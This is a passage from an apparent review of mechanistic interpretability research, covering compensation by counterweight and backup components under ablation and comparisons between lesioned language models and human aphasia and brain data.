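| Zero | 0 | −2 | −9 |
| Mean | 4.25 | 0.13 | −0.5 |
| Resample, one draw | 2 | −1 | −5 |
| Resample, another draw | 6 | 1 | 3 |

In zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling, the data, not the experimenter, determine the dose. Zero ablation gives the two pairs doses that differ by a factor of 4.5. On the false statements, all the signs in the table reverse, so zero ablation gives the first pair a dose of +2, which strengthens the normal signal instead of removing it. Mean ablation is neutral on average if the reference set contains equal numbers of true and false statements, but it can still give a large dose when the two activations in a pair are close together. In the real data, its dose reached a magnitude of 5.1. Resampling from the same kinds of statement gives doses scattered around +1 and −1.

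### One neuron's response, step by step

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later parts of the models responded to the dose. Each part was a single neuron or a single direction in the output of a head or block, chosen because its weights raised or lowered the logits of words about truth or falsity. With the core at a given dose, they replaced a part's activation with its value on the partner statement, with the core dosed in the same way. The part's contribution, *E*, is the resulting fall in the verdict margin. It is positive when the part supports the right verdict and negative when the part opposes it.

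Their proposed law is a straight line:

$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda.$$

Here "own" is the contribution a part makes when the core carries no signal about truth, and γ measures how strongly the part's contribution depends on the core. A part is a counterweight if γ is negative and a relay, which passes the core's signal on, if γ is positive.

In Gemma, a neuron in layer 38 has a γ of −0.727. Its "own" value is −0.332 on true statements and −0.103 on false ones.

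| Dose | True statements: law | True statements: measured | False statements: law | False statements: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1.06 | −1.42 | −0.83 | −0.72 |
| 0 | −0.33 | – | −0.10 | – |
| −1 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

In the intact model, the neuron lowers the margin on true statements by 1.42. At a dose of 0, the law predicts that it lowers the margin by only 0.33. An experimenter who saw only that the neuron's contribution rose after an ablation might conclude that it had taken over part of the core's function, when it had only opposed the verdict less. At a dose of −1, the core pushes towards the wrong verdict, so a neuron that opposes the core supports the right one. The law's prediction differs from the first measured value by 0.36, so it describes this neuron only approximately.

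Of the 81 later parts that the core could influence, 68 had slopes that differed reliably from zero. Fifty-two of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The proportion of counterweights to relays may be different in the rest of the models, because the words in the selection rule determined which parts were tested.

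To test the law, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then predicted the results at +½ and −½. The predictions accounted for 91% of the variance in Llama, 90% in Qwen, 80% in Gemma and 65% in Mistral. But +½ and −½ lie between the doses used for fitting, so any smooth curve should do fairly well. Joining the nearest measured points fitted the new results about four times better than the law did, and a quadratic curve about six times better. The results are good evidence that the response is gradual, but weaker evidence that it follows a straight line. Beyond −1, most responses levelled off and the law no longer held. Each point is also an average over hundreds of statements, so the average could change gradually even if the responses to individual statements changed suddenly at different doses.

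The weights also provide evidence that the coupling exists before the ablation. In each model, γ tended to be larger in magnitude for components whose weights for reading the stream aligned more closely with what the core writes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. This alignment can't predict the sign of γ. Versions of the models without instruction tuning showed the same pattern of responses, so the counterweights evidently arise in pretraining.

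### Two core neurons at once

In the three models with two core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues intervened on the neurons at varying doses, separately and together. At low doses in Mistral, the counteracting parts' average response to the joint intervention exceeded the sum of their responses to the separate ones. They attribute this to the untouched neuron, which still supplies part of the signal when only the other is changed. If so, an experimenter who altered only one neuron would underestimate how strongly later parts depend on the pair.

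The joint response doesn't always exceed the sum of the separate responses. In Gemma, inverting both neurons produced an average response of 0.43, while inverting them one at a time produced 0.34 and 0.13, which add up to 0.47. In Mistral, the joint response at the highest dose was 1.52, compared with a sum of 1.97. This could be because responses level off, so the second neuron adds less once the first has produced a large response.

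All of these results concern one true-or-false task, at the single position where the model gives its answer. They don't show how counterweights behave when a model writes a longer text.

### Recruited backups or released opposition

Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads as dormant until the main ones fail. Ahmad and colleagues tested their alternative explanation on the same circuit in GPT-2 small by varying the signal in two name movers. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the law, all with negative slopes, and five of those seven were backup name movers. A negative name mover had the steepest slope, −0.89, and the next steepest was only −0.13. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the apparent backup is the release of a coupling that was already active.

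A negative slope, however, can mean two different things:

| Contribution to the right answer | Dose +1 | Dose 0 | Dose −1 | Own | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition that weakens | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Support that grows | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 |

Ahmad and colleagues call both of these counterweights. One in Mistral, a direction in the output of a layer-22 head, belongs in the second row. According to its fitted line, it contributes +0.22 in the intact model and more when the core's signal weakens. Calling this released opposition would be misleading, because the direction never opposed the right verdict.

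The backup name movers seem to belong mostly in the second row too. Gong and colleagues found that their combined direct effect already favored the right name in the intact model, at +0.57, and rose to +1.68 after the main heads were removed. The effect also grew step by step as more of the main heads were removed. This fits the claim that the coupling is always present, but the heads are still a real backup, because they supply the name when the main heads can't.

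Rushing and Nanda suggest that such a coupling could arise if several heads can perform the same task and the first one to do so also removes the cue that would prompt the others. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names too. They call the broader idea iterative inference, in which each layer improves on the current prediction instead of carrying out one fixed step. This idea doesn't fit every component, since in their experience heads that continue repeated sequences show little compensation.

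A perfectly dormant backup would have a slope of zero in the intact model and respond only after a sufficiently large loss. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out such a backup. Their evidence on the weaker heads is fragile. When they left the intact run out of the fit, two of the later heads no longer passed their statistical test, but a head in an earlier layer, which the intervention can't affect, passed it.

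*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both kinds of response in one model, Pythia-410M, when it removed ten retrieval heads one by one. Retrieval heads fetch information from earlier in the text. As more of them were removed, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copied tokens did so less, until almost no suppression remained by the tenth removal.

A second experiment separated the two responses by leaving the retrieval heads in place but subtracting their outputs from the input to selected later heads. The suppressing heads again suppressed less, so they respond directly to the retrieval heads' outputs. The backup heads' contribution, which had risen after full removal, stayed about the same or fell slightly, so their response must depend on changes that reach them through other components. Ordinary ablation adds the two responses together, so a single figure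 for compensation doesn't show the size of each.

### Conflicting estimates for normalisation

Estimates of how much normalisation contributes range from about 30% to less than 5%, but they measure different things. The 30% is the share of a head's direct effect that normalisation restored in ordinary text. Gong and colleagues instead fixed normalisation at the intact model's values while removing the name movers. The backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance, so normalisation can't be the main reason for that growth.

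Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation, based on one strongly responding neuron in each of three models. They also point out that normalisation multiplies every contribution by a positive number. This can change the size of a neuron's contribution but not its sign, so normalisation can't explain the switch in the Gemma example from opposing the right verdict to supporting it.

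Ahmad and colleagues' low estimate applies to swapped signals, not to deletions. Deleting a large output tends to shrink the residual stream, while a swap replaces that output with another that may be just as large. In their experiments the stream often grew at high doses, which weakened the remaining contributions instead of amplifying them. They therefore recommend keeping normalisation fixed as a control in deletion experiments. The estimates are compatible, and experimenters who zero a head should still expect normalisation to hide part of the damage.

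### Ablating again after the main components are gone

Whatever causes the compensation, the simplest way to find the components that compensate is to remove the main ones and then repeat the ablations, as Gong and colleagues do. When they ranked the remaining heads of GPT-2 small this way, a randomly chosen backup name mover ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. With the best score based on the intact model alone, the figure was 67%, compared with 50% by chance.

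The ranking depended on removing the name movers first. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth, in the damage they caused and in how far they shifted the output. When they removed these sets instead, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance. The backups evidently respond to the loss of the name movers specifically, rather than to any damage of that size.

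The eight highest-ranked heads were not the same set as the eight known backups. With the name movers removed, holding these eight at their outputs from the intact model lowered the margin by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the known backups and 0.27 for eight random heads, so they accounted for more of the compensation. But removing them along with the name movers gave a margin that differed by 0.99 from the margin when the known backups were removed instead, only slightly closer than the 1.24 difference for random heads. The method is therefore better at finding heads that compensate than at reproducing the published list of backups.

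The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. Across 12 further tests on four kinds of component, the ranking agreed with measured compensation in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues also used the method in eight other models to complete sets of heads that continue repeated sequences. Its additions were better than random ones in all eight models, but better than those from the simpler rule of adding the next-strongest heads of that type in only five.

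Repeated searches don't always find a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified circuits in four models for the distinction between living and non-living things, then removed each circuit's connections and ran the same search on the rest of the model. This second search recovered almost none of the ability in any of the four. These models are therefore unlikely to have a small, strong backup of the kind found in GPT-2 small, at least one that the same search could detect. The study notes that a backup might still exist if it is spread over many more connections, or appears only with different prompts or a different measure of success.

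## Comparisons with aphasia and with the human brain

Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain damage, most often from a stroke. Clinicians classify it by how fluently patients speak, how well they understand others and how well they can repeat what they hear. In Broca's aphasia, speech comes in short, effortful phrases that often lack function words and word endings, while comprehension is relatively good. In Wernicke's aphasia, speech is fluent but carries little content, with wrong words and sounds mixed in, and comprehension is poor. Milder-sounding fluent types include conduction aphasia, in which patients mainly struggle to repeat what they hear, and anomic aphasia, in which they struggle to find words.

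If damage to one part of a language model produced Broca-like text and damage to another part produced Wernicke-like text, the model might handle grammar and meaning in different places. However, Roll and colleagues compare individual symptoms rather than types of aphasia, because patients with the same type can differ a great deal.

### Crossed deficits without separate modules

Researchers were damaging artificial networks to imitate the effects of brain damage decades before large language models existed. Roll and colleagues cite two precedents. Hinton and Shallice (1991) lesioned a small network and reproduced errors like those of deep dyslexia, an acquired reading disorder in which a patient may read "river" as "ocean". Plaut and Shallice (1993) varied the amount of damage and obtained crossed deficits, in which one lesion harms the first of two abilities more and another lesion harms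 the second more. They obtained this result even though neither ability had its own module.

In a double dissociation, one patient is more impaired on one task and another patient is more impaired on a second task. Neurologists have often taken this as evidence that the two abilities depend on separate parts of the brain, but both may depend on the same component. Suppose that 40% of the questions in task 1 fail once the component loses a quarter of its signal, and the rest don't need it. Every question in task 2 needs the component but fails only if it loses more than half its signal. Removing a third of the signal then impairs only task 1, while removing all of it impairs task 2 more than task 1.

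| Signal lost | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 60% | 100% |
| 80% | 60% | 0% |

A patient with the moderate lesion would do worse on task 1, and a patient with the severe lesion would do worse on task 2, although both lesions are in the same place. A strict double dissociation also requires each lesion to spare one of the tasks, which the severe lesion here does not. One of Khemais's small transformers did show a strict double dissociation. Lesioning a single head ruined the model's handling of plain tokens but spared its handling of coded ones, while a larger lesion that included the same head did the reverse.

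Crossed results, in which one lesion harms the first task more and another lesion harms the second task more, are weak evidence that the tasks depend on separate parts if each lesion is tested at only one severity. The evidence is stronger if the same pattern holds at every severity.

### Evidence that damaged models fail like patients

Wang and Li (2025), in *Finding Modularity in Large Language Models*, compared a damaged model with 51 Mandarin-speaking patients and 43 healthy speakers. The people and the model described the "Cookie Theft" picture, a drawing that clinicians use to test for aphasia. The model, VisualCLA, accepts images and Chinese text, and its text component has 32 layers with seven weight matrices each. Wang and Li trained it further on the healthy speakers' descriptions to find the most influential 1% of weights in each matrix, then lesioned those weights.

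BLEU-1, which counts shared words, and BERTScore, which compares meaning, measured how closely the output resembled patients' speech. Lesions in 16 matrices produced output like Broca's aphasia, five produced output like Wernicke's, and three produced output like global aphasia, a severe impairment of words, meaning and grammar. Removing whole layers or single heads produced output closest, on average, to Wernicke's aphasia. The best evidence here for specialised parts is that such small lesions caused different kinds of failure in different matrices.

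Wang and Li conclude that Broca's aphasia was the hardest type to reproduce because it required damage to the most matrices, 16 in all. This follows only if all 16 had to be damaged together. If damaging any one of them were enough, Broca-like output would have been the easiest to produce.

A more serious problem is that similarity scores always give a closest group of patients, even for text that resembles none of them. After the "global" lesions, the model wrote random symbols such as "t-000}", and Wang and Li suggest that the missing weights help encode Chinese characters. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* applied a fuller version of the method to six English models, lesioning groups of matrices together. A classifier trained to recognise machine failures labelled 35 of the 47 answers it could score as machine failures, and only four as any type of aphasia. The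 similarity scores had assigned a story by an intact model, Pythia-1.4B, to Broca's aphasia.

Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, also used the location of patients' brain damage. Of the 410 stroke patients with aphasia in their database, 214 had usable data for picture naming and 184 for sentence completion. For each of 24 language-related regions in the left hemisphere, they fitted a linear regression that used the proportions of each kind of error to predict how much of the region a stroke had destroyed. Among patients left out of the fitting, errors explained at most 26% of the variation in damage to any region.

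They then added random noise to weights in single layers of LLaVA 1.6, the model that Yang and colleagues had damaged in the same way. They entered the model's error proportions into the regressions, which predicted the brain lesion of a patient with those errors. They compared this predicted lesion with the average lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's, and with averages for five patients drawn at random.

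| Test | Model lesions compared | Matched patients closer than random ones | Median gain in correlation | Mean gain in correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture naming | 1,987 | 67.1% | 0.073 | 0.013 |
| Sentence completion | 2,228 | 68.3% | 0.081 | 0.071 |

Moderate damage caused the model to produce mostly semantic errors and unrelated words. With heavy damage it increasingly gave no response, as in severe aphasia. Lesions that caused mainly semantic errors mapped to the ventral stream, the brain's pathway for meaning. Those that caused mainly sound errors mapped to the dorsal stream, which supports the assembly of speech sounds.

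Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge that this last result may come from the patients' data, because the regressions learned the division between the streams from those data. The same objection applies to the main result. For any set of errors, the regressions return a lesion typical of patients who make those errors, and the matched patients make them too. An invented set of error proportions could therefore pass the test if it were similar enough to human ones. The study shows that a damaged model can make errors in human-like proportions, which wasn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that the model's layers are organised like brain regions. Two of the authors have ownership interests in companies that hold patents related to the method.

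Fridriksson and colleagues propose a direct test in which researchers would start with patients who have semantic or sound-related deficits and check whether damage to different layers best reproduces each group's errors. The evidence about layers is mixed so far. Fridriksson and colleagues found the most semantic errors after damage to roughly layers 8 to 20 and relatively little effect from damage to the first five. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* reports that Yang and colleagues also found semantic errors after damage to middle layers, but that early damage stopped the model from responding and late damage made it invent words.

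### Symptoms that go together in patients

Roll and colleagues make the strongest case against a close resemblance. They applied the same marking scheme to their models' responses and to 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a database of speech from people with and without aphasia. They drew 1,000 texts from speakers with each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from healthy speakers.

| Symptom | Human texts | Model texts |
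|---|---|---|
| Meaning unclear | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

The models mostly looped or drifted off topic, while the people more often had trouble with words and meaning. The symptoms also combined differently. For two symptoms with rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ that occur together at a rate of $p_{12}$, the strength of their association is

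$$\phi=\frac{p_{12}-p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}.$$

Speech-language pathologists marked the symptoms in 561 texts, 306 from humans and 255 from models. The φ coefficient measures how strongly two symptoms tend to occur together. For example, if each symptom appears in 20% of texts, chance would put both in 4%, and if both appear in 8%, φ is 0.25. In the human texts, 33 pairs of symptoms had a φ above 0.2, compared with only three pairs in the model texts. Fifty of the human texts fitted one of the classical types of aphasia. None of the model texts did, although about 42 would have at the human rate.

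How models respond to damage explains only part of this difference. Small models often repeat themselves even when intact, and these figures include some undamaged models. Roll and colleagues found that repetition and the combinations of symptoms both depended on how the models chose tokens. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, reduced the number of symptoms by 81% but left their relative frequencies similar. The pathologists also marked texts from fairly light lesions, of 10% to 40% severity, and very rare symptoms can't form strong pairs. Heavier damage might therefore produce more combinations.

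Some differences are also unsurprising because the two systems produce language differently. A speaker assembles words from sounds, whereas a model chooses tokens, which are usually whole words or large pieces of them. Fridriksson and colleagues found far fewer sound errors in their damaged model than in patients, and suggest this difference as the reason. We can infer little from the rarity of these errors about whether a model separates grammar from meaning.

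The two sides only partly contradict each other. Roll and colleagues also found that some lesions came closer to some types of aphasia than to others, and that combinations of symptoms in people and models were weakly related. Fridriksson and colleagues compared a few categories of single-word errors, while Roll and colleagues compared 19 symptoms, many of them in longer texts. Models and patients can easily look alike in a coarse comparison but differ in a more detailed one. Roll and colleagues conclude that the symptoms of aphasia depend on how the human brain learns and processes language, and are not an inevitable result of damaging any system that uses language.

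Their lesioned models also still gave healthy speakers' texts a higher probability than patients' texts, and the lesions didn't change the strength of this preference. A lesion that does change the preference may still not change what the model writes. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* trained adjustable lesions to make patients' transcripts more likely and the comparison groups' transcripts less likely. The lesions had this effect on new speakers' transcripts in 90 of 126 experiments, but the model's own answer showed the intended type of aphasia in only 25.

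### Searching for heads that produce a chosen deficit

An experimenter can also choose a deficit first and search for a lesion that causes it. In October 2026, *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* introduced CLAMP, a method that does this with attention heads. The researchers tested it on 11 models, which told the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. AphasiaBank contains recordings of people doing the same two tasks.

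The search relies on a classifier trained on 2,584 of these transcripts and 259 failed model outputs. It gives each text a probability of belonging to one of five classes, which are healthy speech, conduction or anomic aphasia, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, and "model scrambles" such as loops and stray brackets. Let $s(H)$ be the probability of the target class when the heads in set $H$ are set to zero. CLAMP then takes three steps:

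1. It removes each head $h$ alone and ranks the heads by $s(\{h\})$.
2. It removes the top head, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, until $s(H)>0.5$.
3. It puts back heads that it can spare, until putting back any other would lower $s(H)$ to 0.5 or below.

The first step has the familiar problem of silent lesions. In Llama-2-13B-chat, 1,305 of the 1,600 heads can be removed individually without changing a word of the Cinderella story. CLAMP can't rank these heads by their effect, so it adds them to the lesion in layer order. The positions of the heads in a large lesion may therefore reflect this arbitrary order rather than what the heads do.

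CLAMP reached its target (Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia or any type of aphasia) in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target. The other 12 searches ended in scrambles. The successful lesions ranged from one head to 578. Removing 101 heads from Llama-2-13B-chat reduced its story to "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me", which the classifier gave a 0.89 probability of being Broca's aphasia. When asked separately, the damaged model still answered that it knew the story.

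On the seven older models, CLAMP succeeded in 38 of 42 cases, while the best search guided by the transcripts instead of the classifier succeeded in 10. But CLAMP optimised the score of the same classifier that was used to judge success. Human experts, a more independent check, agreed with the classifier on 90% of the lesioned models' answers. However, the classifier recognised only 38% of Wernicke transcripts in a test without duplicated texts, and it classified the complete sentence "You have to ask for it!" as Broca-like.

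### A located function or a fit to one answer

The researchers tested how the heads in a lesion work together by keeping all but one off and restoring that head's normal output while the model read the prompt. For a typical lesion, this removed the target deficit for 83% of the heads. But it seldom restored normal speech. The classifier labelled 80% of the resulting answers as scrambles and 13% as healthy speech.

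The finding that almost every head is necessary follows largely from how CLAMP works. Its last step discards heads until removing any more would lower the score to 0.5 or below. A head therefore counts as necessary whether it raises the score from 0.49 to 0.51 or from 0.05 to 0.51, so necessity in this sense doesn't measure how much a head contributes.

The heads evidently matter for processing the prompt, because restoring all of them during that stage removed the deficit in 53 of the 54 lesions, even though they stayed off while the model wrote its answer. Restoring them also repaired much of the wider damage. On 15 short questions testing comprehension and repetition, the intact models got a median of 8.5 right and the lesioned models 4. Restoring all the heads raised the lesioned models' median to 8, while the best of the single restorations tested raised it to 5.5.

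Attention heads don't separate neatly into one set for Broca-like deficits and another for Wernicke-like deficits. When CLAMP found both kinds of lesion for the same model and task, the two lesions shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller one. Two sets of sizes $|L_1|$ and $|L_2|$ drawn at random from $N$ heads would share $|L_1||L_2|/N$ heads on average. Across 13 pairs, this predicts 165 shared heads, but the lesions shared 517.

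Some of this overlap comes from the search method. Both searches start from the same single-head answers, and when removing a head made an answer look more Broca-like, it usually made the answer look more Wernicke-like too. Ties also led both searches to add the same heads in the same order. Without the heads that tied in both rankings, the lesions still shared 383 heads, compared with 156 expected by chance. Many of these heads probably support language in general, so removing them makes several kinds of failure more likely.

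If a set of heads carried out a particular language function, removing those heads should cause a similar deficit wherever the model needs that function. But the Broca and Wernicke lesions produced their intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers to new prompts. Across all 54 successful lesions, answers to new prompts still had a median of 2.7 aphasia symptoms each, as counted by another language model, compared with none for the intact models. Most lesions also made correct answers to unrelated multiple-choice questions less likely.

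The classifier does not fully explain why head lesions rarely produced the intended type on new prompts, because it could recognise the types on such prompts when the researchers used steering instead. They calculated the average difference between a model's residual stream when processing patients' transcripts and when processing healthy speakers' transcripts, then added this difference to the stream of an intact model. In the models compared, steering produced the intended type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, and head lesions did so in 1 of 139. A deficit can therefore generalise across prompts without depending on a small set of heads.

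The researchers also tried to reverse the lesions by removing the same direction from the residual stream. If $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length one, they replaced each state $h$ with

$$h-(h^{\top}\hat v)\,\hat v.$$

Removing the matching direction eliminated the target deficit in 53 of 54 lesions, but 52 of the new answers were scrambles. Removing random directions eliminated it in 50 or 51. In a further test, adding a vector to the residual stream eliminated the deficit in 95% of cases when the vector had the matching direction and in 91% when it had a random direction and equal size. None of these interventions restored the intact model's answer. The original deficit was evidently so fragile that almost any disturbance changed it into a different error.

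The evidence suggests that CLAMP finds heads that help a model read prompts, then selects a combination that happens to turn one answer into the target type. This explanation fits the evidence better than the paper's conclusion that its lesions isolate circuits for particular language functions. Pruning alone can test about 15,000 damaged answers to the same prompt. With so many attempts, the search can find an answer that passes the classifier even if no group of heads is responsible for grammar or meaning.

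Comparing the lesions found on the two tasks supports this explanation. In some models, the two lesions shared more heads than chance would predict, but removing only the shared heads never produced the target deficit on either task. Removing both sets together produced it on both tasks in only one of nine pairs, in the small Pythia-1B, where 16 heads were enough for both. A more convincing search would require a lesion to work on many prompts from the start, then test it on prompts not used in the search.

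### Lesions and the prediction of brain activity

Models can also be compared with brains by testing how well their internal vectors predict brain activity. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked which weights this prediction depends on. They used brain scans of 112 native speakers of English, Chinese or French, who had listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language for about 100 minutes. They ran the same text through six models with roughly 7 to 14 billion weights. For each point in the brain, they fitted a regression to predict activity from the model's final-layer vectors. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured activity in recordings not used to fit it.

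To select weights, Cui and colleagues trained each model further on novels in each language. As in *Component-Level Lesioning*, they scored each weight's importance by combining its size with its gradients during this training. They added the scores for the three languages and zeroed the top 1% of weights in every layer and type of component. This "core" lesion lowered the brain-prediction score by an average of 60.32%. Because the lesion was spread across all layers by design, the result doesn't show whether the most important weights are concentrated in a few of them.

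The damage to the models was extreme. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, far worse than the roughly 152,000 it would get by giving every token equal probability. A model in this state may have lost most of the information in its vectors, including information unrelated to how brains process language.

Cui and colleagues also zeroed random weights as a control, to separate the effect of losing these particular weights from that of losing weights in general. They acknowledge that this doesn't fully rule out general damage. They propose testing lesions of several sizes and comparing lesions of different weights that raise the language-modelling loss by the same amount.

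They also argue that a general failure is less likely because accuracy in predicting brain activity fell most in regions associated with language. But the intact models had predicted activity best in those regions, so the correlations there could fall further. If every correlation fell by 60%, a correlation of 0.20 would drop by 0.12, while one of 0.05 would drop by only 0.03.

More selective lesions provide better evidence. For each language, Cui and colleagues looked for weights that ranked much higher in importance for that language than for the other two. If $P_A$, $P_B$ and $P_C$ are a weight's percentile ranks for the three languages, its score for language A is

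$$P_A-\max(P_B,P_C).$$

A weight ranked at 0.99 for English, 0.60 for French and 0.50 for Chinese would score 0.39 for English, the difference between its English and French ranks. Zeroing the top 1% of weights for one language did much less general damage than the core lesion. In Mistral-8B, each lesion reduced how well the model predicted brain activity, most of all for native speakers of the matching language. The English and French lesions also affected predictions for each other's speakers more than predictions for Chinese speakers.

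These lesions all remove the same share of weights, so the number of weights lost can't explain the matching pattern. But the pattern could arise even if the brain had no mechanisms specific to English. Removing weights that a model needs for English should make its vectors less informative about English text, and therefore worse at predicting how English speakers respond to it.

Cui and colleagues nevertheless mapped where in the brain these language-specific effects were strongest. They rescaled the effect of each lesion to run from 0 to 1, then compared the target language's value, $T$, with the average for the other two, $\bar T$, using an index that is approximately

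$$\frac{T-\bar T}{T+\bar T}.$$

The index is 0.2 whether the two values are 0.6 and 0.4 or 0.06 and 0.04. The maps therefore show where a lesion affects one language relatively more than the others, but a high value doesn't mean the effect is large.
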